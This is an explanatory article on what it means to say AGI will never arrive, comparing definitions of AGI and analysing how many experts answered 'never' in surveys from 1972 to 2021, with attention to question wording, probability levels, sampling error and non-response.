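# Will AGI never arrive? How many experts think so, and why

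## What does it mean to say that AGI will never arrive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. A chess program or a spam filter, by contrast, handles only one. The goal dates back to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, but the name is more recent. According to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it from 2001 on. A minority of AI researchers, philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that AGI will never exist, but they mean different things by this. Some think that mathematics or the nature of mind rules it out, others doubt that people are clever enough to build it,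 and a few think the term is too confused to refer to anything that could arrive.

Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. Developers have improved LLMs largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a well-known criticism by the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that a high score shows skill, which developers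 can produce with enough training data without giving a model any general ability to reason.

### One system, several verdicts

On the loosest definitions, Astra is AGI, and so were its predecessors. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, because LLMs could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) quotes Agüera y Arcas standing by that view. Brockman is only slightly more cautious about the date. He told reporters at the launch that people may one day look back and ask when AGI was created, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his remark alongside considerable outside doubt.

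ARC Prize, a foundation known for its AI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the goal as well as reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games, unlike the world, have closed, deterministic rules.

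The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a far higher bar. The institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, for at most five times the cost of human labour. OpenAI's own figures for Astra, collected in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Benchmark scores don't translate directly into performance in an occupation, but it is hard to believe that a system with those scores meets this standard.

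Someone who says today that AGI will never arrive is wrong by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard but could still be right by the institute's.

Much of the variation between definitions of AGI is in whom the machine must match, and at what. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses one well-educated adult as the standard. It divides that adult's abilities into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and leaves out motor skills. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which brings in specialist knowledge from across the labour market. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also lists a financial definition, under which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able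 to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Saying that AGI will never arrive in that sense is partly a forecast of OpenAI's earnings.

### HLMI, superintelligence and the singularity

Many surveys of experts use a term other than "AGI." For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They wanted a term that no camp had already adopted, so they chose "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as "a typical human." One expert wrote back unable to say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they could have specified whether "most" referred to the list of professions or to the jobs most people do.

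*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) kept the name HLMI but deliberately gave it a stricter definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey in the same series, did the same, asking respondents to imagine that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Any machine that meets this definition also meets Müller and Bostrom's, but not the reverse. A person can therefore consistently believe that HLMI in the older sense will exist by 2050 and that HLMI in the newer sense never will.

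Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The U.S. government now uses the word more loosely. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) points out that the underlying legal definition stayed the same.

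The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence, with profound consequences for society. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Someone can reject the explosion without rejecting AGI. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Even if he is right, a machine could still reach the human level and stay near it.

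### Four claims behind one word

The strongest claim is that AGI is impossible in principle, meaning that no machine of any design could have general intelligence, however long people spent building it. This comes close to denying the conjecture behind the Dartmouth conference, that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The two are not quite the same, because a machine might be generally intelligent without simulating anything human. A single working AGI would refute the claim, even if it were extremely slow and expensive. So would a sound argument that general intelligence already arises from some physical process that a machine could copy. The human brain is the obvious candidate, but much of the dispute is about whether a machine could copy the features of the brain that matter for intelligence.

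A more modest sceptic says that AGI is possible but beyond human means. In a 2017 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that "of course this is possible in principle" but wondered whether people are smart enough to work out how. The obstacle could also be material, such as a need for more computing power than anyone can supply. Arguments about what machines could do in principle don't counter this position, because the sceptic already accepts them. Only building AGI would refute it, though lesser progress can weaken it, especially progress on the obstacle the sceptic named. An awkward borderline case is one in which people build systems well short of AGI and those systems design AGI. That would avoid the possible limit on human intelligence that Brooks raised.

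Another view is that people could build AGI but won't, because of a ban, a loss of interest or a catastrophe. The philosopher Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, called such events "defeaters" and gave natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples. Prinz was writing about superintelligence, but the same events would stop AGI. Infobae notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and a stricter law could also cover AGI. Because this view accepts that AGI is feasible, proof of feasibility wouldn't refute it. An actual AGI would, even one built by a secret laboratory in breach of a ban. The view looks much stronger for the next fifty years than for all time, because human extinction is the only defeater that would be permanent by itself. A ban would have to hold everywhere forever, and people would have to never regain interest.

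The remaining claim, made by some critics, is that "AGI" describes nothing that could arrive, just as "the largest whole number" describes no number. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for instance, rejects several popular definitions as inconsistent, partly on the grounds that human cognition is not itself general. No machine, however capable, could refute these critics, because they would still ask what makes it AGI. Refuting them would take a coherent definition, precise enough that people who disagree about everything else could agree on whether a given system meets it.

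These positions do not form a single sceptical camp. Fletcher and Khan (2026) observe in *Pathways to AGI* that anyone who denies that AGI is reachable has assumed that it can be defined. The argument that AGI contradicts a theorem requires the term to have a definite meaning, so someone who thinks the term is empty should reject that argument's conclusion as well as OpenAI's.

### Not soon, not this way, not conscious

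Three other opinions often pass for "never" in conversation and in headlines.

Saying that AGI is far off is different from saying that it will never arrive, since someone who forecasts AGI in the year 3000 still expects it to arrive. Müller and Bostrom separated the two answers by letting respondents either pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". People alive in 2100 can check the prediction "not before 2100", but there is no date by which "never" will have come true.

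It can also mean that today's methods will not produce AGI. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark, and Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, said that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. Neither remark is about machines in general, and Goertzel fully expects machines to pass the human level, which he considers an arbitrary point. Müller and Bostrom drew the same distinction in their questionnaire. Their list of research approaches that might lead to HLMI had one entry for methods "currently completely unknown" and a separate one for the opinion that no method would ever contribute. A researcher who has given up only on LLMs belongs under the first entry.

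The last meaning is that machines will never be conscious. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who say "AGI" are really asking whether the thing has a soul. The philosopher John Searle coined the name "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, but someone can reject that thesis and still expect computers to do everybody's job. Morris and colleagues recommend defining AGI by what a system can do, without requiring it to be conscious or have feelings, and most surveys use similar definitions. Under these definitions, doubts about machine consciousness are a reason to doubt AGI only if some task people can do requires consciousness.

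### What surveys tell respondents to assume

A researcher who expects a nuclear war in 2040 has a good reason to think that AGI will never arrive, but most surveys deliberately exclude that reason. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked respondents to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. Müller and Bostrom later asked theirs to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and Grace and colleagues used the same wording when they asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

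The condition makes sense because AI researchers know something about how hard the technical problem is but have no special knowledge of the odds of war, and without it a single answer would mix the two. As a result, a "never" in such a survey should come from people who think AGI is impossible, out of reach or ill-defined, not from people who expect civilisation to collapse first.

Respondents can interpret the instruction to assume no major negative disruption in different ways. War is plainly such a disruption. A treaty against AGI research might seem like one to some respondents and a welcome precaution to others, and a slow shift of money into other fields is hardly a disruption at all. Grace and colleagues resolved part of this ambiguity with a second instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption". Under that instruction, a respondent who expects laws or customers to keep capable machines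 from being put to work should still count the machines as having arrived.

They also asked respondents, without the condition, in what year machines could take over every occupation. The even-odds date was about seventy years later than for HLMI, which gives a rough hint of what happens when the condition is dropped. Expected disruption could explain some of the gap, but those respondents had also just considered several particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have pictured physical work or actual adoption. The researchers say they do not know the cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition makes legal and commercial obstacles relevant again because it requires a commercially available system, so a ban on sales would keep AGI from arriving even if a laboratory had one running.

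### How sure is "never"?

Someone who says AGI will "never" arrive could hold that belief with any degree of confidence up to certainty. In casual speech, the word can mean as little as "probably not in my lifetime".

Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and respondents could tick "never" for each. The chance that HLMI arrives by a given year can't exceed the chance that it ever arrives, so "never" is the right answer for any percentage above a respondent's estimate of the latter. Someone who puts the chance that HLMI ever arrives at 80% would give years for 10% and 50% but tick "never" for 90%, even though they think HLMI will probably come. Someone who puts it at 5% would tick "never" all three times, and so would someone who thinks HLMI is impossible and puts it at 0%.

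Very slow forecasts make this even less clear. A respondent in 2012 might have given HLMI a 1% chance of arriving in each century, indefinitely, which adds up to near certainty over an unlimited future. The chance would reach 10% around the year 3060, which the respondent could select from the menu. It would reach 50% only around 8900, but the menu stopped at 5000. The closest remaining answer for the 50% date would be "never", even though the respondent was sure that HLMI would eventually arrive.

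## How many experts have answered "never" when a survey let them?

Few surveys of AI experts have let people answer "never", and in those that did, between 1% and 41% chose it. Both extremes depend heavily on what was asked. The 41% comes from a conference vote on whether machines would ever simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The 1% is the share who said there would never be even a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. Most of the other results fall between about 11% and 25%.

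### The missing 38%

In the oldest known expert poll on human-level AI, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it estimated in 1972 how long it would take to get a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie published their answers as a line on a graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Müller and Bostrom later turned the line into a table: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These figures add up to 62%, and the missing 38% can look at first like a huge "never" vote.

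The other 38% almost certainly did not answer "never". Michie's article mentions no such option, and neither does *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023). This history, based on archival papers, describes an earlier use of the same questionnaire. In June 1972 Michie took it to a small meeting of researchers at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como and gave everyone two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. The participants had to place the arrival of human-level machines on a scale from five to fifty years.

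The numbers are more likely counts of people than percentages. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 respondents and says that almost three quarters of their predictions had not yet been proven wrong. In 2015, those were the predictions of fifty years or more. The figures for those answers, 19 and 25, add up to 44, which is 71% of the respondents if the figures are counts (62 in total) but only 44% if they are percentages. So one person probably chose ten years, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, also describes the respondents as roughly evenly split between the last three answers. On this reading, only about five of the 67 scientists are missing, rather than 38%, and they presumably skipped the question.

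Michie's poll had no "never" option, so the nearest choices for a scientist who thought machines would never get there were "more than fifty years" and a blank. The true "never" share could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 25 "more than fifty years" answers and five blanks came from disbelievers, to 45%, if all of them did. Some people certainly had doubts at the time, since the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* that same year.

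### The vote at Dartmouth

The highest "never" share in any of these surveys came from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original Dartmouth conference. The audience included the surviving participants of the 1956 meeting, other prominent AI researchers, a few theoreticians and graduate students funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They answered 39 multiple-choice questions over three days using wireless voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and published three. Nobody has reported what fraction of the audience voted.

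One question was about the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 6 chose the next ten years, 3 chose 11 to 25 years, 14 chose 26 to 50 years, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, a list of such polls, correctly gives the median for the conference as more than fifty years, but the median doesn't show that "never" received as many votes as "more than 50 years".

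The wording closely follows the conjecture behind the 1956 meeting, and the word "every" makes it very hard to satisfy. A voter who expected machines to do all of the world's scientific and professional work but never to have a human sense of humour would have been right to answer "never" if they counted humour as an aspect of intelligence. Another voter who expected the same machines but thought only of reasoning and learning might have chosen a date.

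The two other printed questions, about understanding the brain, drew far fewer "never" votes. Nineteen of 89 voters (21%) said people would never understand the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. For the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised, 15 of 110 (14%) said never.

Some of the gap could come from people not voting, because 34 fewer people answered the question about operations than the one about intelligence. If most of those who dropped out were "never" voters, the gap could exist without anyone having changed their mind. Missing votes can't fully explain the gap for the question about architecture, which only 13 fewer people answered. If everyone who answered it had also answered the one about intelligence, at least 37 of the 50 "never" voters took part, and at most 15 of them said "never" again.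 At least 22 people must then have thought that we will one day understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, but that machines will never simulate the whole of human intelligence.

Those two answers don't contradict each other. These voters may have believed that intelligence involves more than thought, or that knowing the architecture doesn't mean being able to build the machine. Or they may have pressed a button quickly without comparing the two questions. Either way, a good part of the 41% did not base their answer on the idea that the brain can never be understood.

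### Two, seven and twenty-eight

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, is much better documented. They invited four groups of people by email, sent two reminders, and got 170 responses from 549 invitations, a rate of 31%. The groups differed a great deal in both outlook and enthusiasm:

- Of 111 people at two Oxford conferences on AGI, 72 responded (65%). Most did technical work, and Müller and Bostrom describe this group as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence.
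- Of 88 people at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 43 responded (49%). They were mostly theorists, often critical of big claims about AI.
- Of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, 29 responded.
- Of roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, 26 responded (10%).

Someone who belonged to two groups answered once but counted in both, so there may have been slightly fewer than 170 people.

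Respondents could give the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, or tick "never" for any of them. Two respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% chance, seven (4.1%) for the 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% chance.

The 28 presumably include the seven, and the seven include the two, so 21 of the 28 named a year by which HLMI was as likely as not to exist. Only seven people in 170 put the chance below 50% for every year offered. Quoting the 16.5% as the share of sceptics would be misleading, because the arrival of HLMI would not contradict what most of those people believed.

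Müller and Bostrom did not break the "never" answers down by group, so their paper doesn't show whether the 28 were mainly philosophers or included many of the most cited researchers. They also left these answers out of their averages, so their well-known median of 2075 for a 90% chance covers only people who named a year. Counting the 28 as later than any date would make the median later.

### "No method will ever contribute"

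More people expressed disbelief in another question on the same questionnaire. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute the most to HLMI, and respondents could tick as many of the 17 entries as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. "No method will ever contribute to this aim" came near the bottom with 17.8%, or about 30 people.

Taken literally, this is the strongest statement possible in any of these surveys, because if no method will ever contribute to HLMI, it can hardly have a 10% chance of arriving. Yet only two people ticked "never" at 10%. Unless many people left the dates blank, most of the 30 must have named a year for a 10% chance, and at least 23 must have named one for a 50% chance. The share who ticked the box also did not differ significantly between the four groups, although one would expect very few people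 at a conference devoted to building AGI to tick it.

Perhaps some respondents took the entry to mean that no single method would be enough, or used it to register a general doubt. The survey's organisers posted respondents' remarks in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, and one by the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke supports the second guess. Ziemke complained that most of the questionnaire made sense only for believers in HLMI, and suggested that the list of approaches should have included "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved" and perhaps the stronger "I am convinced that the aim will never be achieved". Without the milder option, doubters had to overstate their doubt or tick something else. The 17.8% is best read as a count of people with some kind of objection, and it would be a mistake to add it to the 16.5%.

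Nearly twice as many respondents, 32.5%, ticked the entry for methods "currently completely unknown".

In another comment, J. Mark Bishop explained that the definition of HLMI forced the answer "never", even from someone who expects machines to match or beat people in some narrow professional fields, such as flying military drones. Bishop thought that combining all these separate skills would take an overall understanding, and could not imagine a machine achieving that by following an algorithm. An anonymous respondent similarly listed many things people can do, from scrambling eggs to proving theorems, and found it hard to imagine any number of machines covering them all. C. D. Spyropoulos also doubted that one digital machine could combine so many abilities, but thought biological computers might do much better.

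### The same question in 2017

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, suspected that Müller and Bostrom had surveyed too many AGI enthusiasts, so he put their question to other people. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports answers from 200 authors at two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of an article about poker-playing AI on the news site The Conversation. The robotics experts were either fellows of the engineering society IEEE or authors at a major robotics conference. Walsh gives no response rates. He sent out the robotics questionnaires until at least 100 had come back.

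Walsh kept the old definition of HLMI and the three levels of probability but replaced the long menu of years with eight choices: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". With "after 2100" on the list, people who expected HLMI to arrive very late no longer had to choose "never".

Walsh plotted the answers as cumulative curves and did not state how many people chose "never". The medians give only a rough idea of the number. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the median was 2109 among the AI experts and 2118 among the roboticists. Both dates are later than 2100, so more than half of each group must have answered either "after 2100" or "never". Fewer than half can have answered "never", because otherwise the median would not be a date, but the share could be 5% or 40%.

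The readers of The Conversation were much less doubtful. Their median year for a 90% chance was 2060, so at least half of them chose 2075 or earlier. Their median for a 50% chance was 2039, more than two decades earlier than that of either group of experts.

### Asking for more than AGI

A year before Walsh's survey, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked senior AI researchers a single question. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers recognized for sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) answered.

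Etzioni quoted Nick Bostrom's description of superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most brilliant people at almost everything, from creative science to wisdom and dealing with others, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next ten years. Six fellows (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

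Those 20 fellows are probably the most impressive group to answer "never" in any of these polls, but they were rejecting superintelligence, and some of them may not have doubted AGI. Etzioni also asked for a single answer rather than probabilities, and didn't tell the fellows to assume that science would continue undisturbed. "Never" might therefore have been the answer of a fellow who put the chance of superintelligence at 40%, one who put it at zero, or one who expected governments to forbid it.

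Walsh lists Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among the respondents, but the survey was anonymous, so their individual answers aren't known. One fellow, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a later reply to Etzioni, disclosed that he had answered "more than 25 years".

Emerj, a company that studies the business uses of AI, interviewed a much smaller group, 32 AI researchers with PhDs, and asked when they expected the singularity, if at all. In its undated article *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, 62% of respondents gave a date before 2100, 17% gave a later one, and 21% thought the singularity unlikely ever to occur. "Likely never" was the second most popular answer, after the period from 2036 to 2060.

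The percentages fit 29 people, not 32, which suggests that three of the researchers gave no usable answer and that the 21% is six people. If two of the six had chosen a date instead, the share would have been 14%. The wording is also milder than in the other surveys, since "unlikely ever" means it could still happen. Emerj did not ask for reasons, so the six may have doubted that machines would surpass people, or only that the consequences would be so dramatic.

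### Can it be done, and when?

The largest of these surveys comes from China. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, by Yi Zeng and Kang Sun, collected 1,032 valid questionnaires between May and July 2021. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and Sun works at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng founded. They put the questionnaire online for anyone to answer and shared the link through the messaging app WeChat, so there is no response rate. About 14% of respondents were AI scholars and another 15% worked in AI research and development, roughly 300 people in total. The rest were other natural scientists (27%), scholars in the humanities and social sciences (5%) and people from other professions (38%).

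Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to cover both human-level AI, able to complete every task that people can, and superintelligence. John Searle used the term differently, to mean a machine with a mind. Their survey is useful here because they asked about strong AI in two ways.

Over 76% of the AI scholars and developers said that strong AI can be achieved, and just under a quarter did not say so. Zeng and Sun found no significant difference between this group and the other respondents. They noted that the 76% figure was close to the result of Etzioni's survey, in which 75% of the fellows chose a date for superintelligence.

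Far fewer respondents expressed doubt when the survey asked when they expected strong AI. Of the AI scholars and developers, 87.88% chose one of the dates offered, the last of which was "after 2120". The remaining 12%, around 36 people, apparently chose "never". Zeng and Sun don't print that figure, but they mention people who think strong AI can never be achieved when they discuss this question. Among all respondents, the corresponding share was 11%. So about half of the AI scholars and developers who would not say that strong AI can be achieved seem to have chosen a date anyway. Respondents could skip questions, which may explain part of this. It is also easier to choose "after 2120" than "never" when both are in the same list, especially for someone with only a vague doubt.

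In Zeng and Sun's survey, 12% of people in AI and the natural sciences answered "never" to the date question, compared with 11% of humanities scholars and people in other professions. The difference is too small to matter much, but it doesn't support their conclusion that AI professionals are more optimistic about strong AI than other people are.

The survey also reached 63 people with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies, such as a fellowship of the China Computer Federation. Of these, 80.65% said that strong AI can be achieved, slightly more than in the field at large. One reason given by those in this group who disagreed was that computer science still rests on mathematical logic, which cannot capture the probabilistic character of human society. Another was that people keep developing through interaction with the natural environment, in ways that strong AI would not reflect.

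In the full sample, some respondents who denied that strong AI can be achieved said only that current technology could not achieve it. Others argued that machines cannot have consciousness or emotions, or that the brain is too complex. Still others cited risk, ethics and public opinion, so the Chinese respondents who answered "never" may include a few who think strong AI is feasible.

### The figures side by side

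The table gives head counts where the source states them or where they can be estimated well from the percentages. For Michie's and Walsh's polls, the last column gives only what can be determined from the published results.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What the answer was about | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Not reported | Intelligence at adult human level | Apparently not an option |
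| AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference voters | Not reported | Machines simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% (50) |
| AI@50, 2006 | 89 conference voters | Not reported | Understanding the brain's operations well enough to simulate thought | 21% (19) |
| AI@50, 2006 | 110 conference voters | Not reported | Understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 14% (15) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 experts in four groups | 31% | A 10% chance of HLMI | 1.2% (2) |
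| Same | Same | Same | A 50% chance of HLMI | 4.1% (7) |
| Same | Same | Same | A 90% chance of HLMI | 16.5% (28) |
| Same | Same | Same | "No method will ever contribute" to HLMI | 17.8% (about 30) |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | 41% | Superintelligence | 25% (20) |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts | Not reported | A 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI | Not stated; under half at each level |
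| Emerj, undated | 32 AI researchers with PhDs | Not reported | The singularity | 21% "unlikely" ever (about 6) |
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | About 300 AI scholars and developers | None (open link) | When strong AI will arrive | About 12% (about 36) |
| Same | All 1,032 respondents | None (open link) | When strong AI will arrive | About 11% |

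## What do these percentages measure?

Within the same group of experts, the share who answer "never" can vary widely with the question. At AI@50, 41% of voters answered "never" about one milestone and 14% about another. Among Müller and Bostrom's respondents, the share was 1.2%, 4.1% or 16.5%, depending on which probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) the question specified. Comparing surveys is harder still, because the people differ as well as the questions. In both surveys with a known response rate, most of the people invited did not reply.

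### How much the machine must do

A harder milestone should get at least as many "never" answers as an easier one, because anyone who thinks machines will never reach the easier one should think the same about the harder one. This helps explain why 41% answered "never" for "every aspect of human intelligence", while far fewer did for HLMI, which has to cover only most professions.

Etzioni's poll also set a higher bar than HLMI because it asked about superintelligence, which a machine that does most jobs adequately might never reach. Müller and Bostrom collected some evidence of how many experts doubt this further step. They asked respondents how likely it was that, if HLMI existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years. The median answer was 75% overall but only 50% among the most cited AI authors, who are probably the group most like Etzioni's fellows.

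The 30-year limit complicates this, because someone who expects superintelligence later could also give a low answer. Still, two moderate doubts can combine into a "never". Suppose a researcher gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing and, if it does, gives superintelligence a 50% chance of ever following. Superintelligence is then 40% likely overall, so the researcher could consistently name a year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing and answer "never" to Etzioni's question about superintelligence.

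The milestones can't all be ranked from easy to hard. A superintelligence might outthink everybody and still lack some aspect of human intelligence. It would then meet Etzioni's definition but not the one used at AI@50. Emerj's singularity is also hard to rank because it depends partly on the consequences for society.

### How sure a "never" has to be

Etzioni asked for a single answer, so each fellow had to decide how much doubt amounted to a "never".

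In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the meaning of "never" depends on which of the three probability levels it answers. At the 10% level, it means the respondent puts the chance that HLMI will ever exist below 10%, which is close to ruling it out. At the 50% level, it means the respondent puts the chance below 50%, and so thinks HLMI will probably never exist. At the 90% level, it means only that the respondent is less than 90% sure that HLMI is coming.

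Suppose that everyone answered consistently, and that those who did not tick "never" named a year. Then two of the 170 put the chance of HLMI ever existing below 10%, five put it between 10% and 50%, and 21 put it between 50% and 90%. The other 142 put it at 90% or more. The same survey can therefore support three quite different statements:

- 1.2% thought HLMI almost certainly would never exist.
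- 4.1% thought it probably would never exist.
- 16.5% thought there was a serious chance that it would never exist.

Someone who wants to know how many experts "believe AGI will never arrive" most likely has the 4.1% in mind.

The same four groups also put limits on the average estimate. The average chance of HLMI ever existing was 82% if everybody's estimate was at the bottom of their group's range, and 96% if everybody's was at the top. So on average, respondents gave between a 4% and an 18% chance that HLMI would never exist. This is arguably a better summary than any of the three shares, because it includes the small doubts of people who expected HLMI as well as the large doubts of the seven who did not.

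Etzioni's 25% seems best compared with the 4.1%, because the natural reason to answer "never" to "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" is that one thinks it probably won't happen. On that reading, Etzioni's share is six times as large. His survey's higher bar could explain some of the gap, and so could differences in who was surveyed. Walsh pointed out that the two surveys look similar if Etzioni's question is equivalent to the one about a 90% chance, though he thought the question too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions. For the two questions to be equivalent, a fellow who was 80% sure of superintelligence would have to answer "never", which would be odd.

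The format can also have effects that are much harder to explain. Grace and colleagues randomly split their 2023 respondents in half. One half gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two formats are logically equivalent, but the first half put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second half put it 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom used only the first format, which produces earlier dates. They might have found more doubters with the second, but the difference in dates doesn't establish that the format also affects how many people reject HLMI outright.

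### How far luck could move the results

None of these surveys is large, so a few unusual respondents could have shifted the results. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval. If we drew many random samples from a large population of experts and calculated an interval from each one, about 95% of those intervals would contain the population's true share.

The interval is about 32% to 49% for the 50 "never" votes out of 123 at AI@50, 17% to 35% for Etzioni's 20 out of 80, and 2% to 8% for Müller and Bostrom's seven out of 170 at the 50% mark. Emerj's result, probably six people out of 29, has the widest interval, from 10% to 38%.

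Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between Etzioni's 25% and Müller and Bostrom's 4.1%, but it could explain the gap between Etzioni's 25% and their 16.5% (interval 12% to 23%).

These intervals assume random samples, and these samples were not random. The AI@50 voters were conference attendees who picked up a voting device. Müller and Bostrom chose four convenient lists, and anyone with the link could answer Zeng and Sun's questionnaire. In a talk to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollster Langer (2026) quoted the association's guidance that giving a margin of sampling error for an opt-in or self-selected sample "is misleading". The intervals are still useful as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because a survey of 80 people can't be more precise than a random sample of 80 would normally be, and it may be much less precise.

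### The 113 fellows who did not reply

Etzioni's poll went to 193 fellows, and 113 of them did not answer. If none of the 113 would have said "never", the share among all 193 would be 10% (20 fellows). If all of them would have, it would be 69% (133 fellows). The economists Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that researchers can calculate such limits without making untestable assumptions about the people who did not answer. Without such assumptions, the range here is wide enough to include both a small minority and a large majority.

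Müller and Bostrom's survey has the same problem. With 379 answers missing, the share of invited people who would answer "never" at the 50% mark could be anywhere from 1% to 70%. This range can't be calculated for AI@50, because the number of people in the room is unknown.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), writing about election polls, recommend that pollsters report a "total margin of error" that covers non-response as well as sampling. When nothing is known about the people who did not respond, they recommend the midpoint of the possible range as the estimate, because it minimizes the largest possible error. For Etzioni's fellows the midpoint is about 40%, give or take 29 percentage points, not counting sampling error. This estimate assumes that half of the fellows who did not respond would have said "never". There is no particular reason to assume that, so it would be a mistake to report that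 40% of the fellows ruled out superintelligence.

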